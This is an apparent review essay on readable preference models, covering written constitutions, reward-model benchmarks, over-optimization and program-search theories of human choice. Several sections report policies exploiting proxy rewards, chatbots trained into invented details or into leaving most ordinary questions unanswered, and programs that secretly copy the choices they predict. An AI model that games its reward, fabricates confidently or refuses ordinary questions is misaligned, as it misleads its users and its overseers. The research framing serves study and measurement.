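"Prefer the clearer answer" is four words long because it leaves "clearer" undefined. In ICAI, a neural network interprets the word when it applies the principle. A network with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so the length of the sentence is negligible by comparison.

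Counting all those bits against one rule would penalize it too much, since the same network can interpret any number of rules, much as one programming language can run any number of programs. But the meaning of "clearer" can change with the model, unlike the fixed definition of a program's command. The network also has its own preferences, so a judge can do well with irrelevant principles or none.

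*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reading of a principle depends on the model interpreting it, using six language models and three datasets. When two models both considered an ICAI principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which one it favored 72.2% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency within each model, and the remaining eight percentage points reflect different readings of the same words.

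A list of principles also doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose two principles favor a short answer and a third favors a more accurate one. A majority vote picks the short answer, but a language model that reads the whole list may give more weight to accuracy. Clifford and colleagues found that the two procedures picked the same answer in only 73.4% of test pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of the human ratings and the majority vote matched 60.7%, so part of the model's accuracy came from considerations missing from the list.

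Small decision trees, which check one principle at a time, did worse. A theorem helps explain why. A tree that reproduces a majority vote over d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 32,768 for 31 principles. A tree that follows the most reliable relevant principle needs only 2d + 1, or 63. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to rely on a few principles and can't weigh many weak ones.

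Better principles reduce the problem. Clifford and colleagues' improved method, ICAI+, discards weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing a language model where they fail. The new principles often include exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user asked for brevity. With them, the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs. People can therefore use an explicit procedure for combining principles and lose almost no accuracy. But different models still agreed only 73.0% of the time on which answer a principle favored.

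Two constitutions can also predict ratings about equally well but describe the same raters differently. On PRISM, the principles DeepSeek v3.1 found matched 65.7% of test ratings, and those GPT-4o mini found matched 66.0%. DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and focusing on relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving advice on cash flow.

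Features from sparse autoencoders have a related weakness, because the network computes each feature and its written description plays no part in the prediction. Movva and colleagues had a language model apply each description to 300 pairs, and kept the description if the model's answers correlated significantly with the feature. With that many pairs, a correlation of only about 0.18 would pass. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) similarly labels the features inside a reward model with descriptions written by GPT-4o.

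Executable checks avoid these problems. A few lines of code can test whether an answer has a numbered list or is at least 50 words shorter than the alternative, and they give the same result on every computer. Readers can also find mistakes in the code, as with the GRACE program that gave full marks to an unstarted timer. But nobody knows how to write a short program that recognizes a clear or considerate answer. A sensible compromise is to use code for the checks that can be coded and for combining the results, and to name the model that interprets everything else.

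### Whether edits work

Readable rules are useful because people can change them. In the clearest success so far, Movva and colleagues used a description to find which ratings to edit. They took up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the ratings and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, which is still a poor result for safety. Its other scores did not change significantly.

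Editing a principle works only if the model applying it follows the new wording. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval ratings, its agreement with those ratings rose only from 35.9% to 39.5%. The model mostly kept to its own preferences. Two Claude 3 models followed one of these constitutions much better, though not as well as GPT-4o did. Newer models probably follow unusual rules more reliably, but anyone who edits a principle should check that the model's decisions change.

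Principles can also guide the chatbot that writes the answers. Henneking and Beger put recovered constitutions into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers became shorter, but they won only 47% of comparisons with its usual answers, with a standard error of five points. Xie and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from their rubric-guided judge. It won 54.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, and 57.0% after a correction for style. When the same chatbot was trained with a Skywork reward model, its win rate fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after the correction. The rubric rewards clarity and conciseness, so this difference may be its intended effect. Removing those criteria and retraining the chatbot would test this directly.

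Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a model of their preferences. A language model first names 10 or 15 dimensions on which the options in some area differ, such as emotional depth and humor for movies. The method then fits each person's weights on these dimensions. In one experiment, 449 people chose between movies 20 times. After each choice, some participants saw the preferences the model had inferred and could confirm or delete each one. Others could change the level of a preference, for example from "like" to "indifferent".

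Changing levels raised accuracy on choices not used for fitting by 2.6 percentage points. Confirming and deleting had no significant effect (−0.7 points), but participants clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections. In a parallel experiment on moral dilemmas, both kinds of edit improved accuracy, by 2.3 and 4.5 points. People's approval of a description of their values is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices better.

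Wojtowicz and colleagues have not yet run this experiment with chatbot answers. Good results may be harder to get there, because their 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among such answers, compared with 14 to 17% for movies, wines and moral dilemmas.

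## How neural reward models generalize and fail

Wojtowicz and colleagues' 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers. A neural reward model doesn't need a list of dimensions, because it starts from a language model and processes the whole answer. Pretraining has already given the network internal features for things like tone and topic, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it how to weigh them. Images also call for learned features. A one-megapixel color photo is about three million numbers, and a short formula over those numbers is not a practical way to detect a dog.

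### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the most widely used benchmark for reward models. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. On most prompts, the model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Xie and colleagues reported 86.5% overall for the same model, so scores may vary by a couple of points depending on how the test is run.

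A year later, the top scores had barely risen. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) gave a language model a written evaluation procedure and tools for checking answers, and the model scored 85.0%, compared with 81.1% without the procedure. Its narrow lead over the Skywork model does not show that written criteria beat learned scores, because it has 27 billion weights and the Skywork model has 8 billion.

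The Skywork model does much worse when the right answer depends on who is asking or on what exactly they asked for.

| Test | Task | Skywork model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Find the right answer among four | 84.1% | About 25% |
| RMGAP | Find the answer in the style the prompt calls for, among four | 46.6% | 25% |
| IF-RewardBench | Rank answers by how well they follow instructions | Correlation of 0.13 | 0 |

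In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li collected 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles and wrote prompts that made each answer the best choice in turn. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation that suits teenagers. The best of 24 models picked the right answer 49.3% of the time. The general language model Gemini-3-Flash reached a correlation of 0.51 on *IF-RewardBench* (2026), so models can do the task to some extent. But the same model scored below 76% in every domain of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual users' preferences.

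Small changes in wording can also make reward models less accurate. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases benchmark questions and answers, adds typos, and makes other changes that should not affect which answer is better. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. In the original benchmark's math questions, every right answer used one layout for the final result and every wrong answer used another. Swapping the layouts cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the high score had come from the layout. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on chat, but lowered accuracy on the original questions by three points.

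Reward models can lose more accuracy when the subject changes than when the wording changes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), two kinds of reward model scored 97% to 98% on data similar to their training data but 52% to 56% in a new domain, where guessing would score 50%.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

A reward model can predict new comparisons almost perfectly and still teach the wrong behavior. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of runs. They fitted a small neural network to the labels, then trained one robot on the network's reward and another on the true reward.

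| Task | Network's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on network's reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The networks gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The network gave more reward as that difference decreased, even below zero, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

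Symbolic regression could easily make the same mistake. The formula "spoon − mouth" is shorter than "|spoon − mouth|", so a preference for short formulas favors it unless the data clearly rule it out. But a reader could notice the missing absolute value in the formula before anyone switched the robot on. To find the error in the network, Tien and colleagues plotted how its score changes as each input changes. Such plots are practical for a robot with a modest number of named inputs but much harder to use when the input is a page of text.

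Higher accuracy on held-out pairs did not always lead to better robot behavior. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than networks with 98.5% accuracy that had seen less data. Missing inputs also hurt performance. When the network could not observe the food, the feeding robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot with the same limited view but the true reward.

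More data and a larger network did not help on the scratching task, but adding a ready-made input for "scratched" improved performance drastically. A program search would probably benefit from that input too, so a comparison that gives it to only one method would mostly measure how much the input helps.

### Over-optimization

Training a chatbot on a reward model amounts to a search for answers that score highly, including answers that exploit the model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled the comparisons. The researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels and then optimized answers against the proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though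 the proxy score kept improving. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

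More comparisons improve reward models, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion weights. The highest gold score they could reach using these proxies grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that pattern continues, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. A plain logarithm fits their main results almost as well and would imply 150 million.

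Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of this form for any method that learns only from the comparisons, including program induction. But the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so the comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared. A correct short rule would violate this assumption, because it also applies to new answers. If people's values have short descriptions, programs could in principle exceed the limit. Neural networks that generalize well could too, though the ones in this experiment still improved slowly.

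The latest measurements show a milder pattern than the 2022 curves. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots for 600 steps with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

Readable criteria do not prevent over-optimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a chatbot on written medical rubrics. Its gold score on a different medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Written feedback may still help when the reward model learns from it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only an expert model's numerical scores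 stopped being useful within 200 training steps every time, even with regular updates. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

### The same data, different rewards

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and a network's starting weights influence which one it learns. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. Pairs pretrained with different random seeds chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten models trained on the same data scored the same answers differently, with variances of 3 to 14. Some of that spread could be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes no comparison, but such shifts can't explain why models choose different best answers.

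Wang and colleagues show how far such disagreements can spread. They built one reward model on Qwen3 and another on Llama 3.2, using training data from the same pool, and both reached 79.8% held-out accuracy. They used each reward model to train a Qwen chatbot and a Llama chatbot, then asked all four chatbots about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented studies and towns, and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

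| Behavior | Before training | After Qwen reward model | After Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chatbot invents details | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama chatbot invents details | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen chatbot leaves ordinary questions unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama chatbot leaves ordinary questions unanswered | 21% | 10% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama reward model gave higher scores to advice on how to look things up. Neither model checked facts. The two models were equally accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal any of this.

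### What can be read out of a network

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined the values of ten leading reward models by scoring every possible one-word answer to short questions. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, a model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 versions of this question, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The difference was already present in the language models before any preference training. So a neural reward model, like a language model that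 proposes programs, brings in a prior that nobody wrote down. One-word answers show this prior clearly but are weak evidence of how the model scores a long answer.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules that each remove one feature from an answer, such as formatting or disclaimers, and measured how the scores changed. Together, the rules explained only 6% to 30% of the gain in proxy score that the gold score did not match. Including length raised this share to at most about half. Much of the rest probably comes from the meaning of the answers, such as confidently invented claims, which no simple text rule removes.

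A reward model can compute its score from sparse features, as Llama-SARM-4B does in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. It got 73.8% in Malik and colleagues' test, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary Skywork model with 3 billion weights. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough sign that using sparse features reduces performance only slightly. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as politeness from a network's internal state, gives weaker evidence of what determines the score, because it can succeed even if the score does not depend on that property.

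The accuracy lost by replacing a network with something readable seems to depend mainly on the inputs. On the Moral Machine, where every dilemma is a short list of known facts, Agrawal and colleagues' final formula was as accurate as the network. On chatbot ratings, Movva and colleagues' readable features lost about a third of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Neither study trained a decision tree or program to reproduce the network's scores, which would be distillation in the strict sense. Such a copy should also be tested on answers from a chatbot optimized against the network, because a copy that agrees with the network on ordinary answers may miss the errors that optimization exploits.

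### Conditions for a fair contest

A fair comparison of programs and neural reward models would give both the same data, inputs and pretrained knowledge, then train policies against each. Each published comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Program or readable rule against network | Same data | Same inputs | Same pretrained knowledge | Policies trained against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
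| GRACE against GAIL in BabyAI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues' rubrics against Skywork models | No | Yes | In some comparisons | Yes |
| Movva and colleagues' features against a reward model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kasenberg and colleagues' programs against recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues' formula against a network | Yes | Yes | Yes, none on either side | No |

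The Moral Machine comparison comes closest, although the researchers used their own knowledge of morality to choose the formula's new terms.

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute, and benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for that test. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted its usefulness well when it only had to pick the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. When reward models were used for reinforcement learning, those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good chatbots. Some higher-scoring ones produced worse chatbots because they came from a different base model than the chatbot.

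*RRC* (2026) describes a comparison that meets all four conditions, although both models are neural. One outputs a score and the other generates its judgment as text. Both started from the same language model and learned from the same preferences. The text-generating model ranked answers much better, but using its judgments as scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains.

The same design would work for programs. One language model could be the starting point for the neural reward model and also write the candidate programs. Both methods would use the same comparisons and the same list of computed features. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot would make a good first task, because the true reward is known and the likely shortcut is to omit a single absolute value.

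## Whether a readable program describes what drives the choices

Researchers could compare the feeding robot's learned reward with the true one. They can't do that for a person, so they need indirect ways to tell whether a recovered program describes what produced the choices. Good fit is weak evidence, because a search can find a program that fits the choices without describing what produced them.

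### Programs that copy the answer

DisCo, the system in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, searches for programs that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. A language model writes the programs, and a component called the Validator rejects any that break one of four rules:

- The same inputs must always give the same prediction, so a program can't use random draws.
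- A prediction can't use the choice that it is predicting.
- A prediction can't use later trials. The Validator scrambles the later data and checks that earlier predictions stay the same.
- A program can't use negative list positions. In Python, position −1 is the last item in a list, so a program that looks up "the previous choice" on the first trial would read the final one.

A second component, the Cleaner, looks for constants that hardly differ between people or that are so closely correlated that the data can't separate them. It then has the language model remove or merge them.

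One program that broke the second rule added an "optimism bias" to whichever option the participant had just chosen, then computed the probability of that choice. The added term just copies the choice the program was supposed to predict, though its name suggests a psychological mechanism.

The researchers switched off each component in a planning task, where people make two choices in a row and the first affects which options come next. The table covers searches that started from a standard model of habit, which has a BIC of 257.9 (lower is better). Each row averages five runs.

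| Components in use | Average BIC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Validator and Cleaner | 221.2 | 1.8 |
| Validator only | 218.1 | 3.2 |
| Cleaner only | 199.4 | 38.1 |
| Neither | 158.4 | 65.5 |

The search with no checks produced a much better fit than programs that passed the checks. Those programs gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 60%. One run without checks reached a BIC of 36.8, which means that its program gave the choices a typical probability of at least 91%. People are unlikely to be that predictable in a task with random rewards, so the program had probably used the choices it was supposed to predict.

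Removing the checks did not always lead to invalid programs. When the search started from a model that combines habit with planning, the average BIC was 224.5 without the checks and 221.3 with them. But invalid programs are common enough to check for. GeCCo, an earlier system without these checks, ended with an invalid program in two of five runs on each of three tasks. Some of those programs used the observed responses, and others calculated their own fit incorrectly.

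The Validator detects leaks but does not test whether a program's theory is true, so a program can obey all four rules and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) similarly warns that programs written by a language model can pass validation while implementing incorrect physics.

### Links to age, IQ and questionnaires

If a constant measures how much someone plans ahead, it should correlate with other facts about that person. When DisCo started from the model that combines habit with planning, the weight on planning fell with age in all five runs (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and rose with IQ (0.12 to 0.19). Without the Validator, neither correlation appeared in one run. In that run, the constant for how consistently people pick the better option also correlated negatively with IQ, rather than positively as usual.

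The links are consistent with earlier studies but small. A correlation of −0.22 means that age accounts for about 5% of the variation in the weight. The starting model also already contained this weight, so the search only had to keep it.

In a learning task, judging programs by their correlations with questionnaires would have favored the wrong one. Participants chose among three options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. With both checks on, only one of five runs produced a constant that correlated significantly with any questionnaire. That run's BIC was 76.06, the same as the standard model's, so the search had apparently found nothing better. The best-fitting run had a BIC of 70.27 and no significant correlations. Such correlations can support an interpretation of a constant, but their absence is only weak evidence about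 whether the program is right.

### Where the search starts

The starting program also affects what DisCo finds. On the learning task, searches that started from a blank program, which gives every option the same probability, did better (average BIC 70.6) than those that started from the standard model (74.5), which has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Most runs that started from the standard model improved on it only slightly. On the planning task, the blank start did worse, with a BIC of 240.5 against 221.2 from the habit model. Nobody can tell in advance which start will be better, so it makes sense to try several.

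The best programs from the two starts on the learning task score almost the same, 70.6 and 70.3, but they describe people differently. Both use a single learning rate. In one, the value of an option stays the same until the person tries it again, while in the other it fades in the meantime. If values do fade, a person who stops choosing an option may have forgotten how good it was, and an analyst using the first program could mistake this for dislike.

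Language models start from the published theories they already know. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, using a system called AutoCog. It keeps two rival theories written as programs, runs an experiment for which they predict different results, and has a language model revise or replace the weaker theory. In its task, people choose between two products rated by several experts of differing reliability.

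The team first had simulated participants follow planted strategies. When the choices had no noise, AutoCog recovered the behavior of three textbook strategies almost perfectly after five cycles. But when a language model compared the mechanisms of the surviving theories with the true ones, it rated their similarity at only 0.70 out of 1 on average. The average fell to 0.53 when coin flips replaced three quarters of the choices.

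AutoCog also found four of six unconventional strategies within five cycles, including alternating between the options. It needed 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like the other two, one of which was relying on a single expert. AutoCog therefore does favor familiar theories, but more data can overcome this bias.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found no such handicap with a similar system, Auto-Psych. The researchers planted "alien" rules, such as judging a series of coin flips more random if it has more heads, and Auto-Psych recovered these even better than rules from the literature. But counting heads leaves an obvious trace in the data, which probably made that rule easy to find.

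### Several programs for one mistake

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, measured how often different programs produce the same behavior. They used ARC, a set of puzzles about colored grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the hidden rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The team studied 7,402 wrong attempts by people, after removing trivial ones such as likely misclicks and copies of a grid on the screen.

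The method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, gives a language model a correct program for the puzzle and one wrong answer. For each wrong answer, the model proposes edits to a few lines of the program 15 times, with a limit of two, four or eight edits. The software runs every edited program and keeps those that reproduce the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

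The method reproduced 49.1% of the attempts, with a median of two distinct programs for each wrong answer. On the puzzles where the team tried it, a brute-force search through 16.7 million single-line edits reproduced about half as many attempts as the method did. Many human errors are therefore a few edits away from the right rule.

The programs for wrong answers were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19.1% on average for puzzles with programs written by people. Some of this shortening comes from the method, which can only replace lines and then deletes any line that no longer affects the output. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one, and those programs came out 5.2% shorter. The other 14 points or so are due to the errors, which could mean that people simplify.

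Other program searches should include this control, but it doesn't help with the half of the errors that the method could not reproduce. A program describing someone who makes a rule too complicated may need extra lines, which the method cannot add, so the evidence that people simplify applies only to the errors the method reproduced.

To test how often the method finds the right program, the team made 148 wrong answers by editing correct programs in known ways. When the method could make up to three edits, it reproduced all but one of these answers, but it found the exact edited program only about two thirds of the time. Different errors can produce the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, for example, the solver must expand a single cell into a three-by-three square of a new color. If the center keeps its old color, the solver may have recolored only the empty background, or may have drawn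 the outline and forgotten to fill it in.

Human errors are probably harder than planted ones because their programs needed about 2.8 edits on average, while 124 of the planted errors needed only one. Seeing the same person solve a second grid could help show which rule they follow. If that grid had another colored cell beside the first, a solver who recolors only the background would leave the second cell alone, while one who draws outlines would paint over it.

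ARC puzzles at least have a right answer, so everyone knows which responses are mistakes. Ordinary choices come with no such key.

### Names and comments that mislead

People understand a program partly through its names and comments, which a language model also writes. When DisCo started from the standard model, its best program for the learning task still had "Risk-Sensitive" in its title, even though the search had merged the two learning rates that made the standard model sensitive to risk.

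Another program's comments describe it as "incorporating state transitions explicitly", meaning that it uses the probability that each first choice leads to each second stage. The code contains no such probabilities. It also stores the values of the second-stage options in a list but looks them up by stage number instead of option number, so after someone reaches stage 1, it uses the value of option 1, whichever option the person picked.

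Two other DisCo programs each have a constant labeled "decay factor". One multiplies old values by the constant and the other by one minus the constant, so a decay factor of 0.9 keeps 90% of a value in the first program and 10% in the second. This may explain why, in the questionnaire data, a constant called γ fell with obsessive-compulsive symptoms in two runs and rose in a third, even though all three runs had the same BIC and nearly the same correlations. A psychologist who compared the runs by the constant's name could report opposite findings about the same behavior.

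A verbal summary adds another gap, between the words and the code, because the words need interpreting, as written principles do. AutoCog checks that each program runs and predicts the data, but not that the code does what the accompanying theory describes. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program...*, tried to narrow this gap by writing theories as explicit instructions about what to change and what to hold fixed. Two language models turned these instructions, and ordinary prose versions of them, into programs. The instructions did not make the two models' programs reliably more alike than the prose versions did, and only 19 of 108 preregistered checks passed. Running a program is therefore a more reliable way to learn what it does than reading a summary of it.

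### Experiments where rival programs disagree

When several programs fit the same choices, new choices can separate them, but only if the programs predict different things. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives the usual measure of how useful a question c would be, called expected information gain:

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r|c) × H(M|r,c)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which program is right. The sum is the average uncertainty that would remain after each possible response r. Suppose that the commuter's formula and her 20-minute program are equally probable, and that she would follow the program 90% of the time. Asking her to choose between (2,45) and (3,30) would provide 0.60 bits of a possible 1. Asking again about (2,40) and (6,30) would provide only 0.01 bits, because the formula and the program predict the same choice.

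*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) chose experiments in a similar way to identify simulated agents that learn from rewards. The system needed 5 to 10 times fewer experiments than one that used random rewards, both to predict the agents' choices and to recover the structure of their rules.

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, however, simulated scientists who picked experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. Those who let their theories guide them collected a narrower set of data and were surprised less often. Dubova, one of the researchers, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method* that the theory-guided agents developed "an illusion of progress".

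The commuter example shows how both results can hold. If she really follows the nursery deadline, she will choose (3,30) over (2,45), and the probability of the formula will rise from 50% to 90%. The experiment then replaces one wrong program with another. Choosing questions by disagreement works well when the right program is among the candidates, or close to one of them, as it was for the simulated agents in ATLAS. Random questions are a hedge in case none of the candidates is close to the right program.

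Auto-Psych tested three programs from earlier runs in a preregistered study of how 1,108 people interpret hints. A participant might hear "glasses" and have to guess which of several pictured figures the speaker means. Half the questions were picked for information gain and half at random. Two of the three programs predicted the answers significantly better than the best program they had started from.

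The best of the three programs is not easy to read. It has 17 constants, while the programs it started from had at most seven. When the team removed its parts one at a time, losing the first five made almost no difference to accuracy. One of those five dealt with black-and-white pictures, although every picture in the study was in color. Removing more parts soon hurt accuracy, so most of the extra length contributed something to it.

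### A confirmed theory and its untested rival

AutoCog's main human result shows how much an experiment's conclusion depends on which theories it compares. In one run, it paid for ten small online studies in which experts rated products on a numerical scale. Two theories remained, both with an average squared error of 0.018. In the first, each extra point matters less as a rating rises. In the second, people consider only whether each rating meets a cutoff. The researchers chose the first because the second predicted a nearly even split on 54% of the pairs, compared with 20% for the first.

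They then preregistered three tests with new participants, and all three results matched the first theory's predictions. In one, a product led by a point at the low end of the scale (1 against 0) and its competitor led by a point at the high end (5 against 4). People chose the product with the low-end lead 58% of the time. In another, raising all the ratings by the same amount weakened people's preference from 77.4% to 74.5%, a small effect that barely reached statistical significance.

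The planned comparisons included three textbook rules but not the cutoff theory that had tied. Suppose half of people have a cutoff of 1, 30% have a cutoff of 3 and 20% have a cutoff of 5. The first group picks the product that leads at the low end, the last group picks its competitor, and the middle group sees no difference and splits evenly. The product with the low-end lead then gets 65% of the choices. Averaged over everyone, value seems to level off smoothly, though no one in this example has a smooth curve.

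This is the same problem as fitting one formula to people who always gamble and people who never do. Settling it requires asking each participant enough questions to see whether that person's choices change gradually or at a single rating. The difference is important for a system acting on someone's behalf, because a person with a cutoff of 3 gains nothing when a rating rises from 4 to 5, while a person with a smooth curve still gains a little.

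### Should psychologists automate this?

Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, argue for automating the whole research cycle. Computers can try far more programs than people can write, and can log every one they reject. They propose testing ideas first on artificial participants, which are models trained on human behavior, and running only the most promising experiments on real people. They would also use brain recordings to distinguish programs that predict the same choices, since a program that tracks a hidden value can be read as a claim that the brain represents that value.

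The same paper warns that search can return different programs with identical behavior, that language models pass on their biases, and that artificial participants can drift toward the average person. The most serious outcome it describes is "persuasive-looking results that are scientifically hollow".

Critics think the project is mistaken from the start. Iris van Rooij, a computational cognitive scientist, says in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* that "you simply can't automate science", and she especially objects to artificial participants. Donkin, Dunn and Shiffrin earlier criticized a plan for large integrated experiments as another attempt to automate scientific thinking, and expected the plan to slow progress.

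The objection to artificial participants is strong against systems such as *Automated Prototyping of Behavioral Experiments with Large Language Models*, which revises its experiments based on language models' responses. It is weaker against AutoCog and Auto-Psych, whose main results come from real people. Their success at predicting the behavior of new participants also makes a flat "can't" hard to defend. But the tasks were narrow, and Prystawski and colleagues concede that a program can fit better, and even be shorter, without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

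Prystawski and colleagues also worry that theories will become more alike if every laboratory relies on the same few language models. Repeating a search would not reveal this, because each run would miss the same alternatives.

### An audit for a recovered program

These studies suggest five checks for anyone who wants to rely on a program as an account of a person's choices:

1. Plant known programs. Simulate people who follow them, with as many choices and as much noise as in the real data, and count how often the search returns the right mechanism. Include some rules that no textbook contains.
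2. Repeat the search with new random seeds, several starting programs and more than one language model. Report every program that fits about equally well, and trust the parts they share more than the parts they don't.
3. Change one input at a time. In the code, remove each part and see whether the predictions get worse. With people, change the suspected cause and see whether their choices follow.
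4. Run new experiments on which the remaining programs disagree, with some questions picked at random. Write down the predictions first, and score them person by person.
5. Give readers the program and some new cases, and ask them to predict its output.

The first check also shows how strongly a model's win in a comparison supports that model. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) simulated data from five models of how people learn sequences, then fitted all five to each dataset. The model that generated the data won 98% of the time when it was the easiest to identify and 68% when it was the hardest. Most of the errors favored one model that overfitted the others' data, so a win for that model on real data is weaker evidence than a win for any of the others.

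DisCo's two programs for the learning task would be a good case for the third check. An experimenter could make one option unavailable for either 5 or 15 trials and then make it the best option. People should take longer to return to it after the longer gap if values fade, but the length of the gap should make no difference if values don't change.

The fifth check tests readability directly, and the published evaluations of DisCo, AutoCog, Auto-Psych and LeGris and colleagues' method do not include it. It would be easy to run by showing half the readers the original names and comments and the other half neutral labels such as "constant 1". If the original names made readers worse at predicting the output, as "decay factor" easily could, the program would be less readable than it looks. The person whose choices the program describes should be one of the readers, because she may recognize a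 rule she uses or object to one she does not use.
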